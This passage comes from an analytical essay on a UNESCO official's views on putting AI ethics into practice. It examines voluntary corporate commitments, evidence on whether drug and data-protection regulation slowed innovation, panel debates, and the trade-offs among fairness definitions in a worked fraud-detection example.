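The researchers used a language model to read company documents, and recorded an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The figures therefore show what companies disclose. Thomson Reuters later wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the evidence doesn't establish this, because some may conduct them without saying so. But large companies, which can best afford such work, were overrepresented in the sample, so the figures for business as a whole may be worse.

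Among companies that follow a formal framework, 53% cite the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. This suggests that companies pay attention to rules that carry penalties, though some may cite the Act only because they must comply with it.

The headline figures don't separate UNESCO's signatories from other companies. Ranking Digital Rights' *G4d. Impact assessment* allows a small comparison, but its scores date from 2022, before the agreement. It rates 12 telecoms companies on how well they assess their algorithms' effects on users' rights. Telefónica came first with 88%, followed by AT&T with 50%, and six companies scored zero.

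Telefónica, like Microsoft, was therefore already doing some of this work before it signed. The scores can't show whether signing changed anything.

### Is this the self-regulation that Squicciarini criticised?

Squicciarini's May 2022 slide "Downsides of self-regulation" lists human rights violations, privacy issues, diversity and inclusion, and bias, among other problems. The next two slides are about the lack of a global standard and benchmarks. Less than two years later, UNESCO celebrated an agreement under which companies largely police themselves.

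The two positions are easier to reconcile if her main objection was that each company wrote its own rules, because the signatories accepted a standard that governments had agreed on. If she was objecting that nobody outside the company enforces the rules, the agreement doesn't address that. The slide is only a list and predates the agreement, so it doesn't show which objection she meant or what she thinks of the agreement.

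Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, made the objection about enforcement at the February 2026 panel. He said society can't leave these decisions to the judgement of companies whose objective is profit. He also pointed to social media, which governments allowed to spread without regulation and whose effects he thinks are now partly irreversible. Squicciarini replied that she couldn't agree more with the need for global coordination, but that was another part of his argument, so her reply doesn't show that she agreed with him about companies.

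In their 2026 report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO warn that without mandatory standards and clear legal accountability, company practices can be "inconsistent and opaque". But in the foreword, Lidia Arthur Brito, then acting head of Squicciarini's sector, argues that companies should act "voluntarily and transparently" rather than wait for legislation.

Brito's argument is the best case for voluntary commitments. AI is changing faster than most legislatures can act, and some countries will have no AI law for years. A multinational can apply one set of practices in all those countries immediately. Large companies can also share their tools with small ones that can't afford an ethics team. A public promise gives employees, customers and investors a specific standard to cite when a company falls short. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management already support the data project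 behind the report.

Most of this depends on disclosure, because investors can't hold a company to a promise if they never learn whether it did the work. UNESCO could partly fix this without new legal powers by asking each signatory to publish one completed ethical impact assessment.

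## Why does Squicciarini say that practice is the hard part, and is she right?

Squicciarini argues that governments have already agreed on what AI must respect, and that the hard part is turning this agreement into what officials and engineers do. She is right that this is difficult, but part of the difficulty comes from the principles themselves, which leave many difficult choices open. She is also too confident that ethics does not hold back innovation.

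### Her argument from 2022 to 2026

In her May 2022 slides, Squicciarini contrasted long-standing principles with the Recommendation's detailed actions, whose aims included "necessary regulations to ensure the rule of law". She also listed the downsides of self-regulation. Under the title "AI is in the hands of few", she noted that groups in the United States and China file and receive most AI patents.

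She returned to inequality in February 2024, when she moderated a panel at the Global Forum in Slovenia. According to the Government of Slovenia's *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle*, she asked how the international community could address unequal resources and the large disparities in what private companies earn from collecting data. There is no record of her own answer.

Squicciarini said biased algorithms "cause real harm, not virtual one" in UNESCO's *Paving the Way for Responsible AI*, an October 2024 press release about a toolkit for the G7 countries. Her example was people who do or don't receive support. This helps explain why she wants developers to deal with ethics early, before their software wrongly refuses anyone support.

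In May 2025 she told Das that AI ethics "must not be an afterthought". She called for ethics by design, which means considering human rights and ethical effects from the start of a system's design instead of correcting harm afterwards.

Squicciarini made this point most fully on 20 February 2026, at the panel she moderated in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript, she said that "what is very challenging is to go from principles to practice", because people sometimes know what they need to do but not how to do it. The exact wording is unreliable, since the transcript misspells her first name and at one point renders Jelassi's surname as "jealousy", but her meaning is clear. She defined ethical AI as technologies that respect human rights, human dignity and fundamental freedoms.

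She also suggested that people may be unable or unwilling to decide what technology should do for them, but can agree on what they *don't* want it to do. She had told Das something similar. Starting with what people don't want is sensible, since a list of bans needs less agreement than a shared vision of the future.

Even a ban needs a lot of detail, though. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It also had to specify that software that detects tired pilots doesn't count as emotion recognition.

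Squicciarini shares this emphasis on practice with UNESCO. Sasha Rubel of UNESCO promised to discuss how to "translate ethical principles into practice" in a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), a year before member states adopted the Recommendation. According to Xinhua, Regnér said at the Riyadh forum in September 2026 that participants would explore the same question and that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

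Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), a doctoral student, summarised a roundtable that Squicciarini chaired in Rotterdam. In her summary, "responsible" AI emphasises technical considerations, while "ethical" AI is grounded in human rights. The distinction fits Squicciarini's definition, but Bremmers-Carrasco doesn't attribute it to her, so it shouldn't be quoted as Squicciarini's.

### Young people, jobs and the few who own AI

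Squicciarini is optimistic about what young people can do with AI. She told Das that with a computer and the right training they can already solve problems in their own communities, and that the economy responds once someone has met a need. She compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, and said people should be ready for it, not frightened.

She added that young people need digital literacy, grit, and social and emotional skills in addition to coding. Her earlier research on US jobs similarly found that AI-related work required cognitive and socio-emotional skills as well as software skills.

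Her optimism is harder to reconcile with her worry about concentration. A student with a laptop can build a useful tool, but it will often depend on a model that a large company owns, and the company can raise the price or withdraw the model. Training does little to reduce that dependence.

The people who lose work also may not be the ones who get the new jobs. Participants at the Rotterdam roundtable were more worried about this. Bremmers-Carrasco records concern that AI agents could displace workers, including highly skilled professionals, although the same agents could give small firms cheap access to expertise.

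### Did regulation hold back new medicines?

The New Delhi panel had "Balancing Innovation and Ethics" in its title, and Squicciarini opened by rejecting the idea that the two need balancing. Her example was pharmaceuticals, a heavily regulated industry. She said that it might be her own ignorance, but "I have never seen one single study being able to prove" that regulation had hindered the industry's innovativeness, productivity or remuneration.

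Economists have published evidence of this since the 1970s. Most of it concerns a 1962 US law, which Congress passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in several countries. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law required them to show that it worked too. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over trials in humans, and effectively ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't reject it within 60 days.

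Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known study in 1973. He modelled how the number of new drugs responded to demand between 1948 and 1962, used the model to predict the number after 1962, and attributed the shortfall to the law. New drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 in the decade after, according to Econlib. He concluded that the law cost consumers, on balance, about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at his university.

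Peltzman used ratings by hospitals, expert panels and the American Medical Association to check whether the missing drugs were useless. The ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

His method has a more serious weakness, which is that other things changed at about the same time. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, published in 1978, considered three other explanations:

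- companies had already made the easier discoveries
- thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious
- better science had made safety testing more thorough and more expensive, whatever the law required

All three should have affected Britain too, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used it as a comparison. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of earlier research spending, adjusted for inflation:

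| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. It then fell faster in Britain, around the time Britain tightened its own rules. In the main statistical model, the 1962 law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3.

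That is probably an underestimate, because they assumed that regulation caused none of Britain's decline before 1971, even though Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963. But they had only two years of British data from before the US law, and two countries are a small sample.

So Squicciarini's claim is wrong about innovativeness and productivity, unless "prove" requires a standard of evidence that almost no work in economics meets. These studies provide less evidence about remuneration. Average early sales per new drug rose from about $1.7 million a year to $3.2 million over the decade, but development costs rose much more.

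Lighter rules don't always produce more innovation, and the number of inventions is a poor measure of public benefit. Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, found that easier approval of generic drugs discouraged innovation, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, but that consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost. Speed also matters a great deal for some products. Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars.

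### How approval can build trust

The best economic support for Squicciarini's side is a mathematical model in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009). In the model, a company has a product of uncertain quality, and a regulator whose standards are higher than the company's can keep it off the market. The company can run up to two experiments, with public results, before it applies for approval or gives up.

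The regulator's veto leads the company to test more than it otherwise would. Some poor products never reach the market, and buyers know more about the ones that do, so they are more willing to try a product and quicker to switch to a better one. In the model, this happens even if approval does little to improve safety or quality.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit studies miss this effect, which is a fair criticism of Peltzman's study. But their result is theoretical, and they acknowledge leaving out some of the costs of regulation. Their result is also about how much people *use* products. A country could have fewer new medicines and more trust in each of them, so Peltzman and Carpenter could both be right.

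### A closer comparison: data protection and apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more direct test, because software is more like AI than medicine is. From May 2018, it required app developers to get users' permission for many uses of their data and to let users see and erase that data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced both total app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. The remaining European apps did become less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data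 Protection Regulations*.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns criticised the study in a response hosted by the University of Oxford (2022). They pointed out that it lacked a control condition and a key variable, and argued that it probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. For example, if Google had been clearing out old apps at the same time, a before-and-after comparison could look much the same. Peltzman's study has the same weakness, but app researchers had no equivalent of 1960s Britain to use as a comparison.

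The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero. Asking for consent and handling erasure requests take work, and a hobbyist with a free app may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

### What carries over to AI?

People can't judge a drug by looking at it, and they usually can't judge an AI system that way either. Independent testing could make both easier to trust. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also compared the two in a speech transcribed by the United Nations. He said a drug can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review, and asked whether the world takes the same care with AI.

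A drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas companies keep changing AI systems and customers find new uses for them, so a single approval of an AI system would quickly go out of date.

The other difference is that UNESCO cannot make companies run tests or refuse them entry to the market, and trust in Carpenter's model depends on a regulator that can do both. The comparison with pharmaceuticals, if it is the right one, therefore supports binding national law more than a voluntary standard. The costs that Peltzman and Janßen measured also came from binding law, so the Recommendation is unlikely to cause them until a government legislates.

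The Recommendation is more cautious than Squicciarini was. In its preamble, UNESCO (2021) says that addressing ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development". This is an aim, and governments can pursue it while admitting that a particular rule holds back some innovation or development. They would then have to ask whether the protection is worth that loss, which is a better question than whether there is any loss.

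### How the panel replied

Nobody on the New Delhi panel defended the trade-off between innovation and ethics, but several speakers disagreed with parts of Squicciarini's argument.

Jelassi, who once chaired a telecoms company's board, said the tension was between innovation and *regulation*. He thinks ethics helps innovation because people trust and use ethical systems more. The economic evidence supports his version better than hers, since her example was about regulation. But he understates how much ethics can slow innovation. Three extra months of testing for bias delay a product by three months, whether or not a law requires the tests.

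Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, disliked attaching the word "ethics" to technology. She said people will never share one set of ethical values, so there will always be bad actors, and humans must be accountable for what they do with technology. She proposed checks at every stage from design to sale, followed by a trial in a sandbox. This is close to what Squicciarini means by ethics by design, so the two agree on practice though they disagree about its foundation.

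Human rights are a partial answer to Ghosh, because governments with different values can still accept the same legal duties. In October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. But a government can let a resolution pass without intending to do much to carry it out, and criminal gangs aren't parties to it.

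Benifei's example of social media is the best argument against waiting. He thinks some of the harm is permanent, though he offered no measurements, and governments are only now discussing limits for minors and labels for deepfakes. If some harms are permanent, it can make sense to accept some lost innovation to avoid them. Early rules can also be wrong, which is a good reason to make them easy to revise.

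Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University who has worked on AI for 40 years, said people were doing both innovation and ethics wrongly. In her view, developers start with generative AI and then look for problems to use it on. They have also built AI on a Western, individualist idea of intelligence, and she thought a system based on the African tradition of Ubuntu ("we are, therefore I am") would look completely different. She said people treat ethics as scolding and regulation as a set of permanent prohibitions. She wanted governments to test, evaluate and change their rules, much as engineers do with technology.

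Ghosh replied that the hammer complaint was "a luxury of the developed countries". She said that countries with little money already have to choose their problems carefully, and pointed to an online collection of AI projects from more than 30 countries, on problems such as malnutrition. Dignum then clarified that hammers are useful but people need a whole toolbox.

Dignum also rejected Jelassi's view that technology is neutral, arguing that designers build their own choices and data into it. She seems right, and ethics by design depends on this point, because there would be little reason to worry about ethics at the design stage if a system's effects came only from its users.

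Goldman gave the most practical example of ethics and profit favoring the same choice. Salesforce's voice feature has to understand different accents, including those of deaf people, and designing for them makes it more accurate. Squicciarini welcomed this as evidence that inclusion produces a better product. That argument holds when the excluded people are potential customers, but it's less convincing for a language with 5,000 speakers, where the extra sales may never cover the cost.

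Rita Soni, an audience member, asked whether companies responsibly employ another group, the roughly half a million "impact workers" who help develop AI. Ghosh answered that start-ups are growing faster in India's smaller cities than in its largest ones, which was relevant to who designs AI but not to how companies treat these workers.

### Are the principles ready to put into practice?

Squicciarini's argument depends on her claim that "sometimes we know what we need to do". The most serious objection is that often we don't, because the principles conflict or are too vague to follow.

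Fairness is a good example. Suppose the hypothetical city that wants software to detect benefit fraud receives 10,000 claims from each of two districts. Fraud accounts for 4% of claims in the north and 1% in the south. The software treats the districts equally in two ways. In each district, it catches half the fraud, and one in five of the claims it flags is fraudulent.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
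| Fraudulent claims | 400 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Honest claims flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 8.3% | 2.0% |

An honest person in the north is about four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the other district. The city could make that risk equal, but then either the software would catch a different share of the fraud in each district, or its flags would be less reliable in one than in the other. As long as the fraud rates differ and the software makes mistakes, the city can't have all three kinds of equality. The fairness principle doesn't determine which one the city should give up.

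Principles can also conflict. To find out whether the software is biased against disabled people, the city needs to know which claimants are disabled. Privacy is a reason not to collect that information, and the Recommendation doesn't rank one principle above the other.

Dignum thinks the subject is vague too. She called AI an "empty signifier" that politicians use to mean magic, and wished good luck to anyone trying to regulate magic.

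Squicciarini's definition of ethical AI partly addresses this because it rests on human rights, which courts have interpreted for decades. "Discrimination" therefore has a more settled meaning than "fairness", and judges have a method for deciding when a limit on privacy is proportionate. But she went too far in saying that technologies which respect rights, dignity and freedoms will "for sure" serve humanity. For example, the concentration of AI patents in two countries bothers her, but it doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights.

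Another defence is that people clarify their principles by putting them into practice. The city may not know what it means by fairness until it has to choose between two versions of the software. Huub Jansen, of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, described something like this at the 2024 forum in Slovenia. According to the Government of Slovenia, he said that everyone wants trustworthy AI and a fair distribution of resources but no one knows how to go about it, and that his colleagues were mainly learning by doing the work.

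This is a good reason to start before the principles are perfect. It also means that implementation includes political decisions about who loses out from a mistake. Governments could adopt the Recommendation by acclamation partly because it left those decisions for later. If the city doesn't make them openly, its software supplier will probably make them when it sets the threshold for flagging a claim.
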